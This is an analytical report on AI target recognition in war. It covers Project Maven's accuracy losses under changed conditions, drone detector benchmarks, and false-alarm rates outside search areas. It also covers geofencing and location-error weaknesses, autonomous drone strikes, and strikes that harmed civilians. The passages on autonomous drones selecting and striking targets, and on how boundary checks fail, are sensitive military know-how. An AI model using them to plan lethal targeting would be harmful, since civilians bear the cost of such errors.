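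In Ukraine, early in 2022, the detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The algorithms could not recognise tanks, tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, or recognise objects in snow. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, Manson says the AI was not adapted "to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks". As in the Air Force test, several conditions changed at once. The country, season and type of vehicle were all new to the models, and nobody has published a result that isolates the effect of any one of them.

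In response, the team collected satellite pictures of the Russian armoured column on the road to Kyiv and asked suppliers, including Microsoft and Amazon, to retrain the algorithms. Manson told The Wire China that scores "started to come back up", but gave no final figure. A recovered score would mean little if the test pictures showed the same column as the training pictures. A military column on a main road also contains few farm vehicles. A model could therefore learn from it to find Russian armour again without learning to tell it apart from civilian lorries, though whether this happened is not public.

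The way the team chose its models could also have made them look more accurate than they were. The Economist's review says that in 2021–22 the team cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. If the team ranked them on one set of pictures, some will have scored well on those pictures by chance and will have done worse on new ones. A fair estimate of accuracy requires pictures that were not used to choose the models.

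### Maven since 2024

These percentages describe models from 2024 or earlier, and the current ones are probably better. CSIS writes that "by all accounts" Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since the Army exercises of 2023 and 2024, but its evidence is about speed and scale. The system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. That number depends on how fast people and software can process targets, and it would be the same if some of the targets were mistakes.

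SCSP's *Sensing the Threat* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, argues that the technology for automating imagery analysis "has finally caught up to the ambition". It blames institutions for the fact that US defence and intelligence organisations still rely predominantly on human analysis. Another possible explanation is that analysts have seen the models perform poorly in unfamiliar places.

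Manson is less confident than SCSP about more recent work, on Chinese ships. In 2023 the US military began a large effort to collect pictures of Chinese vessels and train algorithms on them. The algorithms recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration to General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But Manson told The Wire China that, despite an enormous amount of data, accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be". On a boat with a single camera, a drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking. In the podcast she added that target recognition had not yet been successful on the autonomous drones the military is developing, partly because it is difficult to fit the algorithms to many different aircraft.

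A large destroyer is about 150 metres long, so it spans some 500 pixels in a satellite picture where a pickup spans 18. It also has few civilian look-alikes. If recognition at sea is still unreliable, there is little reason to assume anyone has solved the harder problem of recognising pickups on land, though progress on ships may be a poor guide to progress on vehicles. None of these accounts gives a current accuracy figure for land vehicles.

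### Satellite pictures from later years

Open research can separate two causes that the military figures mix together. Pictures from a new place may be harder for any model to read, and a model may also do badly because it learned from the wrong pictures. Let A(old, new) be the accuracy of a model trained on old pictures and tested on new ones. The total loss then splits into two parts:

A(old, old) − A(old, new) = [A(old, old) − A(new, new)] + [A(new, new) − A(old, new)]

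The bracket that starts with A(old, old) measures how much harder the new pictures are, and the one that starts with A(new, new) measures how much accuracy is lost by training on old pictures. Calculating them requires training a model on pictures from the new place, and the Air Force and Maven accounts do not report such training in enough detail.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *WILDS*, a collection of tests for distribution shift. One test asks a model to sort satellite pictures into 62 kinds of building and land use. The researchers trained the model on pictures taken between 2002 and 2013. It scored 59.7 per cent on other pictures from those years and 53.0 per cent on pictures from 2016 to 2018. The lowest score for any region fell much further, from 58.3 to 32.3 per cent. Africa, which had supplied few of the training pictures, scored lowest in the later years.

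Adding pictures from the later years to the training set raised the lowest regional score to 48.6 per cent. By the formula above, about 10 of the 26 points lost were due to harder pictures and about 16 to training on old ones. This split is approximate because the lowest-scoring region may differ between runs. Models since 2021 have scored higher, and the task involved whole scenes rather than finding vehicles. Still, the result is a reason to distrust a single average score for a detector that an army plans to use in one district.

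The scores in the table come from tests that used different tasks and measures, so a larger drop in one row does not mean that model is worse.

| Test | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force missile program, new angle and sensor | Good, no figure given | About 25% |
| Maven, Afghanistan to the Philippines | 70% | 30% or lower |
| Maven, tanks in general to tanks in snow | About 60% | 30% |
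| WILDS, later years, all regions | 59.7% | 53.0% |
| WILDS, later years, lowest-scoring region | 58.3% | 32.3% |

Shaya's radar experiment with unfamiliar scenes comes closer to the military task than WILDS does, but it included no military vehicles.

### The cost of a small onboard computer

A drone that recognises targets without a radio link has to run its detector on a computer it can carry and power. Steckler's figure for the resulting loss of accuracy, roughly 30 per cent, compares the best detectors for such devices with their laboratory variants. It does not measure the effect of moving to a different theatre of war. The figure appears to come from Sapkota and Karkee (2025), *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution*, judging by the order of links in Steckler's paper. That paper reviews the popular YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family of detectors. The company Ultralytics publishes several generations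 of them, each in sizes from "nano" upwards.

The review compares detectors by mean average precision on COCO, a public set of everyday photographs with 80 classes of object, including cars, buses and trucks. For each class, testers lower the threshold step by step and record the precision p at each level of recall r. The average precision is the area under the resulting curve:

AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

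The score averages results over all classes and over ten levels of required overlap between the detector's box and the true one, from 50 to 95 per cent. A detector can therefore lose points by missing objects, misclassifying them, reporting objects that are not there, or drawing boxes that fit poorly.

The smallest detector in the YOLO26 generation scores 39.8, and the large version scores up to 53.4. The best larger rival in the review scores 56.5. The smallest detector scores 30 per cent lower than that rival ((56.5 − 39.8)/56.5), which is probably where Steckler's number came from. It scores 25 per cent lower than the large YOLO26 version.

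Sapkota and Karkee have since updated the review, in September 2026, to cover a newer generation called YOLO27.

| Generation | Smallest version | Large version | Shortfall of the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26 | 39.8 | 53.4 | 25% |
| YOLO27 | 42.3 | 60.4 | 30% |

The small detector improved by 2.5 points and the large one by 7, so the gap between them grew. Steckler wrote in August 2026 that the kind of model drones usually carry had generally plateaued on leading benchmarks. That was a fair description of the smallest versions at the time, which had gone from 39.5 in 2024 to 39.8 in the next generation. Scores have started to rise again with the newest version.

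Drone builders accept the lower score for the sake of speed. On an ordinary processor, the smallest YOLO26 takes 38.9 milliseconds per picture, or about 26 pictures a second. The large version takes 286.2 milliseconds, or between three and four pictures a second. A vehicle at 60 kilometres an hour moves nearly five metres, about the length of a pickup, while the large version processes one picture. Storing a network's numbers less precisely also saves time, and the review reports that YOLO26 loses little accuracy from it. Most of the 30 per cent gap therefore comes from using a smaller network, and a drone with a stronger computer could avoid part of it by running a larger one.

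The 30 per cent figure comes from COCO, which consists largely of photographs taken from near the ground and has no class for a technical or a military lorry, so it cannot be read as a 30 per cent increase in wrongly identified vehicles. The review contains no test in which a small and a large detector both move from one theatre to another, so the 30 per cent cannot simply be added to the losses in the table of changed conditions. A small network might lose more accuracy when the place changes because it has less capacity to learn varied examples, or it might lose about the same share. Testing both sizes on the same footage from the new theatre would show which is true.

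### False alarms on civilian vehicles

None of the published results from these tests give the share of civilian vehicles that a detector reported as military. The Air Force figure combines all errors. The tank figures appear to count missed tanks, and the Philippine and Ukrainian figures come without a definition. WILDS and the YOLO benchmark have no military classes. Kraus reports that more than half of early detections were incorrect, which does concern false reports but doesn't separate vehicles from rocks, trees and clouds.

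A fall in recall reveals little about how often a detector mistakes civilian vehicles for targets. Suppose that in its training theatre a detector reports 60 of 100 tanks and mistakes 20 of 1,000 civilian lorries for tanks. In a new theatre, it might detect fewer vehicles of both kinds and report 30 tanks and 5 lorries. Or the unfamiliar background might cause more false alarms, so that it reports 30 tanks and 200 lorries. Recall is 30 per cent in both cases, but the false-alarm rate is 0.5 per cent in the first and 20 per cent in the second. Manson's remark that the algorithms in the Philippines "couldn't recognize anything" sounds more like the first case, whereas the flying school buses in Somalia resemble the second.

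The only published density of false alarms comes from The Economist's review, which says Maven was still making ten false detections per square kilometre long after it went into use in Ukraine. This figure is useful for planning an analyst's workload. If a square kilometre contained two real targets and Maven detected both, only 2 of its 12 detections would be correct, a precision of 17 per cent.

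The review does not identify the ten misidentified objects or state how many vehicles were present, so it does not provide a false-alarm rate for civilian vehicles. If all ten were civilian vehicles in a village with 200, the rate would be 5 per cent. On open farmland with 20 vehicles, it would be 50 per cent. If all ten were rocks and shadows, it would be zero. The people who checked Maven's detections in Ukraine could presumably have told which objects were civilian vehicles, since they had to look at each box to know that it was wrong.

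## Why do false alarms multiply outside the intended search area?

A detector raises more false alarms when more civilian vehicles are in view, even if its false-alarm rate stays the same. An army can therefore reduce false alarms without changing the detector by searching only areas with little civilian traffic. The aircraft maker Airbus (2026) gives an example of an order that limits the search area for its drone software: "Find all surface-to-air missile systems in the defined area".

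A search area also makes each detection more likely to be right. If a commander draws it around a wood where an enemy battalion is hiding and leaves out the nearby motorway, a large share of the vehicles inside will be military. This benefit disappears if the system also reports vehicles on the motorway.

### The same detector on both sides of the line

Suppose a search area contains 40 military vehicles and 160 civilian ones. A detector with a recall of 90 per cent reports 36 of the military vehicles. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it also reports 8 of the civilian ones. So 36 of its 44 reports are correct, a precision of 82 per cent.

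The surrounding district contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 5 are military. At the same threshold, the detector flags as military an average of 4.5 military vehicles and about 500 civilian ones, so its precision is below 1 per cent. The last column of the table shows the results if distribution shift also raises the false-alarm rate to 20 per cent. All the numbers are invented.

| | Inside | Outside, same false-alarm rate | Outside, higher false-alarm rate |
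|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Civilian vehicles | 160 | 9,995 | 9,995 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Military vehicles reported | 36 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Civilian vehicles reported | 8 | about 500 | about 2,000 |
| Precision | 82% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The larger number of civilian vehicles outside the search area multiplies the false alarms by more than 60, and distribution shift then multiplies that total by four. The false-alarm rate could plausibly be higher there because a town has buses, vans and delivery lorries that the developers may never have seen in pictures of the search area.

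The effect of the detector and the effect of the place can be separated:

military vehicles reported ÷ civilian vehicles reported = (recall ÷ false-alarm rate) × (military vehicles ÷ civilian vehicles)

The detector's recall is 0.90 and its false-alarm rate is 0.05, a ratio of 18, both inside and outside the intended search area. But the ratio of military to civilian vehicles is 0.25 inside the area and only 0.0005 outside it. Multiplying the two ratios gives 4.5 correct reports for every false alarm inside the area, and one correct report for every 111 false alarms outside it.

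To be as precise outside the search area as inside, the detector could mistake only one of the 9,995 civilian vehicles outside for a target, a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent. A test inside the area can't confirm such a low rate, because it includes only 160 civilian vehicles. Even if the detector made no mistakes on them, its real false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.9 per cent. This follows from the rule of three, which says that if something never happens in n independent trials, its highest plausible rate is about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. A rate of 1.9 per cent would produce almost 190 false alarms outside. A good score inside is therefore weak evidence of precision outside, even if the detector works equally well in both places, so testers need pictures of ordinary traffic from outside the area.

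A boundary acts as a crude version of the Bayes correction for class shares. It sets the chance of finding a target outside to zero and leaves the scores inside unchanged. This is practical because nobody has to estimate how many fighters' trucks are in the district. But it removes a missile launcher ten metres outside the line from the results, and it does nothing to lower the score of a farmer's pickup just inside.

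### Where software can enforce the boundary

The search area's boundary is drawn on a map and doesn't appear in the image, so a detector works the same way on both sides of it. Other software has to compare locations with the map, which it can do when the camera captures an image, when the system reports a detection, or when the system allows an attack.

Controlling where the camera looks prevents false alarms. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) describes a June 2026 trial on Salisbury Plain in England in which drones flew to a set location, divided up the sector and picked out targets among woodland. BAE Systems' *How AI can help frontline drone operators* (2025) describes a controller that works only within set limits, such as a chosen surveillance area. The drones also have geofencing, which keeps them from flying across a line. The AI can neither access nor override the geofencing,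 so a mistake by the AI cannot move the fence.

A drone that stays inside the search area can still see vehicles outside it. Suppose a drone flies at 100 metres with its camera tilted forward to cover angles from 10 to 50 degrees below the horizontal. On flat ground, the picture extends from 84 to 567 metres ahead. At the edge of the search area, the detector could be processing traffic more than half a kilometre outside. Defense Advancement's *Jet Aircraft Pairs with UAV in UK's First Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Demonstration* describes a safety system that overrides a drone's autonomy to keep it in a safe operating area. That system limits where the drone flies, so the camera still needs a separate limit.

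A location filter at the reporting stage can keep most of the 500 false alarms from reaching the analysts, but it also drops real threats just outside the search area. A commander might reasonably want to see those threats, marked as outside the area and unavailable for attack.

The last chance to enforce the boundary is just before an attack, when the software can check the target's position again. In a British test in Wales, eight drones found their own targets and a person approved the strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026). The BAE Systems controller also suggests an action for an operator to confirm. A person's approval enforces the boundary only if that person can see where the target is relative to it. If this is the only check, somebody also has to deal with every detection from outside the boundary. Even at 72 seconds per detection,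 the pace the US Army hopes for, that would take one person about ten hours.

An army can use all three checks, and each can catch some failures of the others. But all three usually rely on the drone's estimate of its own position, so one navigation error can make all three fail.

### A Swedish drone chooses its own target

In January 2026, a drone at a Swedish test range chose and struck a target within limits that people had set. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026) reports that the small drone, an ALMA from BAE Systems, found several objects in the snow, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The targeting software came from Scaleout, a company that grew out of Uppsala University. People defined and started the mission, and a pilot stood by but did not intervene. InternetUA was retelling Amir's TechRadar article, *This NATO-backed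 drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026), whose headline adds that the drone relied on "a human-drawn map".

Press accounts differ on whether the drone had a radio link. The headline of *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) refers to "zero external comms", while InternetUA describes a continuous connection during the exercise. Both could be right if the pilot had a link for safety and the targeting software did not use it.

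The maker's fullest account, Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), describes a strike demonstration at Karlskoga in fog at −18 °C. It names a different drone, the Airolit S1, and different targets: a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, however, mentions an ALMA demonstration at the Winter Demo 2026, a BAE Systems Bofors event. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* may therefore describe another flight with much the same software. According to InternetUA, BAE Systems Bofors left the strike out of its press release about the event.

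NATO was indirectly involved. Scaleout (2024) announced that NATO's technology accelerator, DIANA, had chosen it for a project on updating models without collecting all the raw data in one place, and Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) confirms this. NATO does not appear to have published an account of the strike.

A location filter would need to run before the drone's software saves or shares a detection. According to Scaleout's description, the software detects objects with the smallest version of YOLOv8, an older generation of the YOLO detectors. It estimates each object's position, saves the detection in an onboard database, and shares it with the ground station and other drones whenever a radio link is available. If the filter only hid boxes on the operator's screen, detections from outside the search area would remain in the database, and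 another drone might act on them.

The software then ranks the detections with a weighted formula based on their class, their confidence and how often the drone has seen them. One detection always ranks first, even if all of them are false alarms. If the formula gives missile launchers a high value, a water tanker mistaken for a launcher could outrank a real engineering vehicle. Whether the software sets a minimum score for an attack is not public.

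Scaleout's article doesn't mention a boundary or give the number of civilian vehicles or false alarms. The trial is good evidence that a small onboard computer can run the whole sequence from search to strike. Testing whether a boundary works would require placing vehicles on both sides of it, including civilian vehicles that resemble targets, and counting what the drone selected. Scaleout warns that a fixed detection model "reflects the conditions it was trained on", and expects it to perform worse with Arctic conditions, camouflage and new kinds of target.

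### How detections get past the boundary

Small errors in measuring the camera's angle can cause large errors in a vehicle's estimated position. For the drone at 100 metres, a vehicle 10 degrees below the horizontal is 567 metres away. If the recorded camera angle is wrong by one degree, the filter calculates the distance as 515 or 631 metres. That error is enough to place a car that is on a road outside the search area in a field inside it.

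Scaleout's software estimates distance from the apparent size of an object:

distance = focal length × real size ÷ size in the image

The focal length describes how strongly the lens magnifies. The software assumes a real size based on the object's class, so if it misclassifies an object, it can also misjudge where the object is. Suppose the detector mistakes a 12-metre civilian lorry 400 metres away for a 6-metre command vehicle. The formula then gives a distance of 200 metres. If the boundary is 300 metres ahead, the lorry is outside, but the software records it as inside, so the filter would fail to remove the kind of vehicle that is most important to remove.

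In Scaleout's field tests, errors of 0.5 to 5 per cent in single frames shrank to one or two metres after the software averaged several frames. Averaging reduces errors that vary from frame to frame, but it wouldn't correct the lorry's position, because the software would use the same wrong size each time. It also wouldn't correct a steady error in the drone's satellite position. Checking against the drone's height and camera angle might reveal the wrong size, but Scaleout doesn't say whether its software does this.

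An army can allow for location error by moving the boundary inwards. If the search area is a square two kilometres on each side, a 50-metre margin removes about 10 per cent of it. The system will miss any targets in that strip, so commanders have a reason to keep the margin small.

Camera rotation adds to the error. Scaleout's software takes about 30 milliseconds to process a frame. In that time, a drone flying at 20 metres a second moves only 60 centimetres, but a camera turning at 60 degrees a second turns 1.8 degrees. This shifts the estimated position of a vehicle 500 metres away by about 16 metres, unless the software matches each frame with the camera's angle at the moment of capture.

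Vehicles also move, so a location that was correct at detection may be wrong by the time somebody approves an attack. At 60 kilometres an hour, a vehicle covers 500 metres in 30 seconds. When Scaleout's drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position, keeps searching, and begins its approach once a new detection exceeds a confidence threshold. If the drone follows an army lorry out of the search area and loses sight of it, the camera will be pointed at ordinary traffic when the drone searches again. Scaleout describes no test of whether the new detection is the same vehicle.

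Civilian vehicles can also drive into the search area, and a badly drawn map can include them from the start. Suppose the boundary in the worked example wrongly includes a road that carries 1,000 civilian vehicles during the search. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the detector produces 50 more false alarms, and its precision falls from 82 to 38 per cent. The location filter can't correct this, because the road is inside the boundary on the map. The same problem occurs with an accurate map if residents return to a village that was empty when a planner drew the boundary.

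### A Lancet hits debris

A weapon can hit something else even when its target has passed every location check. Combat footage published in late January 2024 showed a Lancet-3, a Russian drone that explodes on impact, locking on to an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment and striking a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites the footage as an example of reported faults in the drone's automatic lock-on. Drones with this kind of machine vision store an image of a target and follow it, but they still depend on people to tell one target from another.

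The cause of the swerve is not public. The software may have confused the debris with the vehicle, or the steering may have failed. The footage doesn't involve a civilian vehicle, and nothing links the error to old training data. But it does show that a weapon approved to hit one object may hit another. If a car had been where the debris was, correct classification and location at lock-on would not have protected it.

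To prevent such an error, software would have to keep checking the target until the drone could no longer turn away, and there may be little time for this. In May 2025 a Ukrainian drone maker said that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away, and that the drones had trouble homing in on moving ones. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers that distance in 25 seconds. Newer drones can probably recognise targets from further away, but many also fly faster.

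### Does a boundary make autonomous search acceptable?

In the worked example, a boundary around the search area raises precision from less than 1 per cent to 82 per cent without any improvement in the detector. A boundary is also easier to inspect than a neural network. A commander can find out whether civilians have left a wood, but can't easily predict which pickups a network will misclassify. And if the geofence that enforces the boundary runs on separate software, as BAE Systems describes, it can keep working when the AI makes a mistake.

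Autonomous weapons have also been in service for decades. InternetUA points out that Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch. A Harpy looks for radar signals, which ordinary cars and lorries do not emit, so it does not have to tell similar-looking vehicles apart. Its record therefore supports autonomous search for distinctive targets more than for armed pickups.

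Even with a perfect boundary, 8 of the 44 detections inside are civilian vehicles, so a drone that attacked every detection there would hit a civilian vehicle in nearly one attack in five. The Article 57 duty to verify a target applies to each attack, and a vehicle's presence in a search area is only one piece of evidence about it.

An imperfect boundary can be much worse. Suppose the location filter lets through one in ten detections from outside. That adds about 50 false alarms to the 8 inside, and precision falls to 39 per cent. If the false-alarm rate outside is 20 per cent, precision falls to 15 per cent. A wrong map or a disabled filter could let through that many, but location error alone rarely would, since most vehicles in a district are far from the boundary and a drone may never film most of them.

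Some rules limit how the decision to attack is made. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine currently prohibits fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, and that the UN has called for a ban on such weapons. It also reports that the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy wants Ukraine's prohibition changed. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports Ukraine's claim that AI was choosing the final target of a Russian drone whose wreckage killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. A person who makes the final decision can stop an error that the search boundary didn't prevent, provided they have time to look and a clear enough picture.

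Relying on a search area to protect civilians is reasonable when the targets are tanks in a wood that civilians have left, but it is a weak defence when they are pickups near a village. It also conflicts with one of the main reasons for building autonomous drones, their ability to continue when an enemy jams their radio links. Jamming can disrupt satellite navigation too, and without a known position a drone can't determine whether a vehicle is inside the search area. Some drones navigate by comparing the ground below with stored maps, but snow or destroyed buildings can make the match unreliable. Jamming can still stop the attack if the drone holds its fire whenever its position is uncertain, but if it attacks anyway, the boundary no longer protects the traffic outside.

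## Have such errors led to attacks on civilian vehicles?

No known published account, whether from an exercise, a test range or a war, describes a system that flagged civilian vehicles outside its search area because of old training data. Documenting such a case would require knowing where the vehicle was relative to the area's boundary, who was using it, and which training footage caused the model to mislabel it. Journalists can sometimes find out who was in a vehicle, but the other information is in software logs and training archives that armed forces keep secret. Kraus notes that Project Maven has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years. The lack of a documented case is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred.

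Some strikes on civilian vehicles involve part of the sequence. In one, a detector reportedly found the vehicle before any person did.

### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the Syrian hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Three men were driving a van through the nearby village of Barisha. The only survivor, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, says they worked at an olive press and were driving home. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, most American surveillance was aimed at the hideout, and Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. It killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo and blew off Barakat's right hand.

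NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) reconstructs that night's events from a redacted copy of the military's assessment. At 11.26 pm, troops saw the van approach a junction where US forces had just engaged combatants. It turned towards the compound, with American ground troops about 344 metres ahead, and no one tried to stop it for the next 165 metres. At 11.27, an aircraft fired warning shots across the road about 15 metres in front of the van. The van kept going, and US forces hit it. At 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. When the men fled the van, US forces fired at them again.

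The military treated the van's failure to stop as a sign of hostility. A pilot also reported secondary explosions, which would suggest weapons on board, but the assessment could not establish what had exploded. According to an early report, people in the van had fired on the helicopters, but an official later wrote that they had not. One analyst recommended a top-secret annex on the evidence that the men were combatants. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, found no record that anyone wrote it.

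Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* recounts that the 14-page assessment nevertheless concluded that the raid had harmed no civilians. Investigators apparently never contacted Barakat. The Zomia Center, a non-profit group that advocates for victims of military strikes, has receipts showing that he was taking olives to a press in the days before the raid. Larry Lewis, a co-author of CNA's study of AI and civilian harm, told NPR that he would call the attack a misidentification. About five years after the raid, NPR reported that a second review was nearly finished, but the Pentagon never released the results.

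No public evidence shows that the detector made a mistake. It correctly reported a vehicle. It is not known whether it used a more specific label, such as "technical", what confidence score it gave, what footage the model was trained on, or whether anyone had set a search area that night. If the men were civilians, as most of the evidence suggests, the documented error was the conclusion people drew about the van in roughly a minute.

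The software's role is also less certain than the human role. NPR's account of the military's file describes troops seeing the van and does not mention Maven. Both accounts could be right if a Maven detection led the troops to look at that road. The troops might also have noticed the van anyway as it drove towards them.

If Maven did find the van first, Barisha shows how a correct detection can put civilians at risk. Suppose troops wrongly judge one in 50 of the civilian vehicles they examine to be hostile. If they notice 100 civilian vehicles on their own, they will misjudge two. If a detector points out 200 more, they will misjudge another four, even though the detector correctly labelled all 200 as vehicles. The detector's false-alarm rate would not include these extra mistakes.

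### Water containers in Kabul and southern Lebanon

Just Security suggests that software may have nominated the cars hit in the Kabul strike of August 2021 and the Lebanon strike of November 2023 as targets. People had loaded water containers into both cars, and a model might still associate such loading with car bombs. There is now evidence against this explanation for Kabul, as Kraus writes in the review of Manson's book that the strike took place without any assistance from Maven. Another program could have been involved, but nobody has named one.

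The human errors in Kabul are much better known. The people watching mistook water containers for explosives. NPR points out that the military then claimed to have seen a secondary explosion, as it had at Barisha, and later admitted that this was wrong. In both cases people took a flash on a screen as proof that the vehicle had been armed, a mistake they could have made with or without a detector.

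Much less is known about the strike in Lebanon. A family was fleeing as fighting between Hizbollah and Israel increased. After they loaded supplies into one of their cars and drove on, an Israeli missile hit the car, killing a grandmother and three of her granddaughters. The girls' mother survived. The Israeli military was reportedly using AI to help choose targets at the time, but no public evidence connects any AI program to this strike. It is not known whether the people who authorised the attack had seen the family loading the car, or how they interpreted it.

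### A parked car in Iraq

On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a deadly drone attack on an American base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that the military had been using computer vision "to identify where there might be threats". Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) calls Moore's statement the first time the US military had publicly linked AI to individual strikes.

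One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, who was standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later accepted that the night's strikes had killed one civilian, and Airwars identified him as al-Rawi. His family received a letter of condolence dated January 2025 but, according to his brother, no compensation.

When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson first said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Both answers would be true if the investigators had never checked whether AI was used, though Airwars treats them as contradictory. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and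 reports that they have not covered the technology used to choose targets.

The reason for the attack on the car isn't public. If the car belonged to a militia commander, the target may have been correct, and the failure was that nobody noticed a man standing beside it or gave his presence enough weight. If a detector or an analyst mistook an ordinary car for a military one, the case would be much closer to the error that old training data could produce. The weapon could also have been aimed at something else and missed. It is unconfirmed whether AI assisted the strike at all, although Al-Rawi's death is often described as the first confirmed death from an AI-assisted strike.

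### Tracing the software's part

To determine whether software contributed to a death, investigators have to establish from records whether a program detected or nominated the target, and judge whether people would have attacked without it. At Barisha, people might not have attacked, since human observers had reportedly missed the vehicle. If analysts have watched a building for months, however, a detection may add nothing to what they already believe.

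The records are poor even for the simpler of these questions. Maven's part in the Barisha raid became public seven years later in a journalist's book; neither military review had disclosed it. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), the version of the Airwars investigation published by The Intercept, concludes that this makes it almost impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw firm conclusions. Just Security has called on Congress to require disclosure.

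AI's role in newer strikes may be easier to trace. Airwars reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. The agency's then director acknowledged this in 2025, more than a year after al-Rawi's death. An investigator who finds the notice in a target's file at least knows that AI produced some of the evidence. But the notice only helps if it stays with the file as the information moves from analyst to commander, and if investigators look for it.

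### Drones that choose their own targets

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news outlet, summarises a New York Times investigation based on Ukrainian experts and officials who examined the wreckage. The drones in the attack carried cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas through which an operator could have controlled them. The experts believe an operator programs such a drone to fly to a chosen place, where it picks the exact target itself, such as a propane tank. They say its code showed which kinds of target its developers had trained it to recognise.

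If this account is right, the software may have worked as its developers intended. People chose a petrol station in a city, and a drone trained to find propane tanks would look for one there. With a more accurate detector, the drone might have hit the tank more reliably and killed more people. The remedy is to forbid or prevent the choice of such targets, whereas a detector that mistakes farm pickups for armed pickups needs better training data or a stricter check.

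The account comes from one side in the war, and the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's report, though reporters saw two similar drones with the same kind of computer. What the drone's camera detected in its last seconds is unknown, as is whether the drone hit what its software had selected. The operator could have meant it to hit a tank while the software locked on to a car at the pumps.

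Russia's V2U drone raises the same difficulty. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that the V2U is probably a fully autonomous weapon and that Russia continues to develop and deploy it "despite resulting civilian casualties". Ukrainian analysts found that intercepted V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control them but had enough computing power to recognise targets. Observers have seen V2Us choose their own targets and fly in groups, apparently using visual markings to coordinate.

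The finding is good evidence that civilians have died in attacks by a drone that probably chose its own targets, but it doesn't establish why they died. The drone might have confused a civilian vehicle with a military one, attacked a kind of civilian object that its developers had deliberately included as a target, or hit a real military target with civilians nearby. An investigator would need the class list and last images from a recovered drone, and the identity of whatever it hit, to find out which happened. Explosions tend to destroy the class list and images, so investigators can learn more from drones that fail to detonate than from those that explode.

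### An old record in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children killed, while Baker's *Kill Chain* (2026) puts the death toll at 175 to 180 people, most of them girls aged seven to twelve.

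According to The Decoder, which relays the findings of the Los Angeles Times, the failure stemmed from an outdated record. The United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. People reviewed the building several times using seven-year-old imagery and did not update the record.

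This resembles the problem of old training data, since in both cases an armed force relies on information that was once correct. But the two errors have to be corrected differently. An analyst can open a target record, see that the site is listed as a "naval facility" and correct the entry. A detector has no such entry for farm pickups, so its developers would have to discover the error by testing and then retrain the network without knowing exactly which old images had caused it.

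The role of AI at Minab is unclear. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, a language model inside Maven Smart System, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Baker argues that the press focused on Claude when the targeting ran on Maven. Neither source shows that Claude or Maven proposed the school as a target. A computer-vision model might have correctly labelled the school as a building without correcting the false record.

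Speed may still have made the old record more dangerous, because checking it takes time. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics gave this warning at a Washington hearing in September 2026. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. It is not known whether anyone used it before the strike. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

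### Somalia before and after Maven

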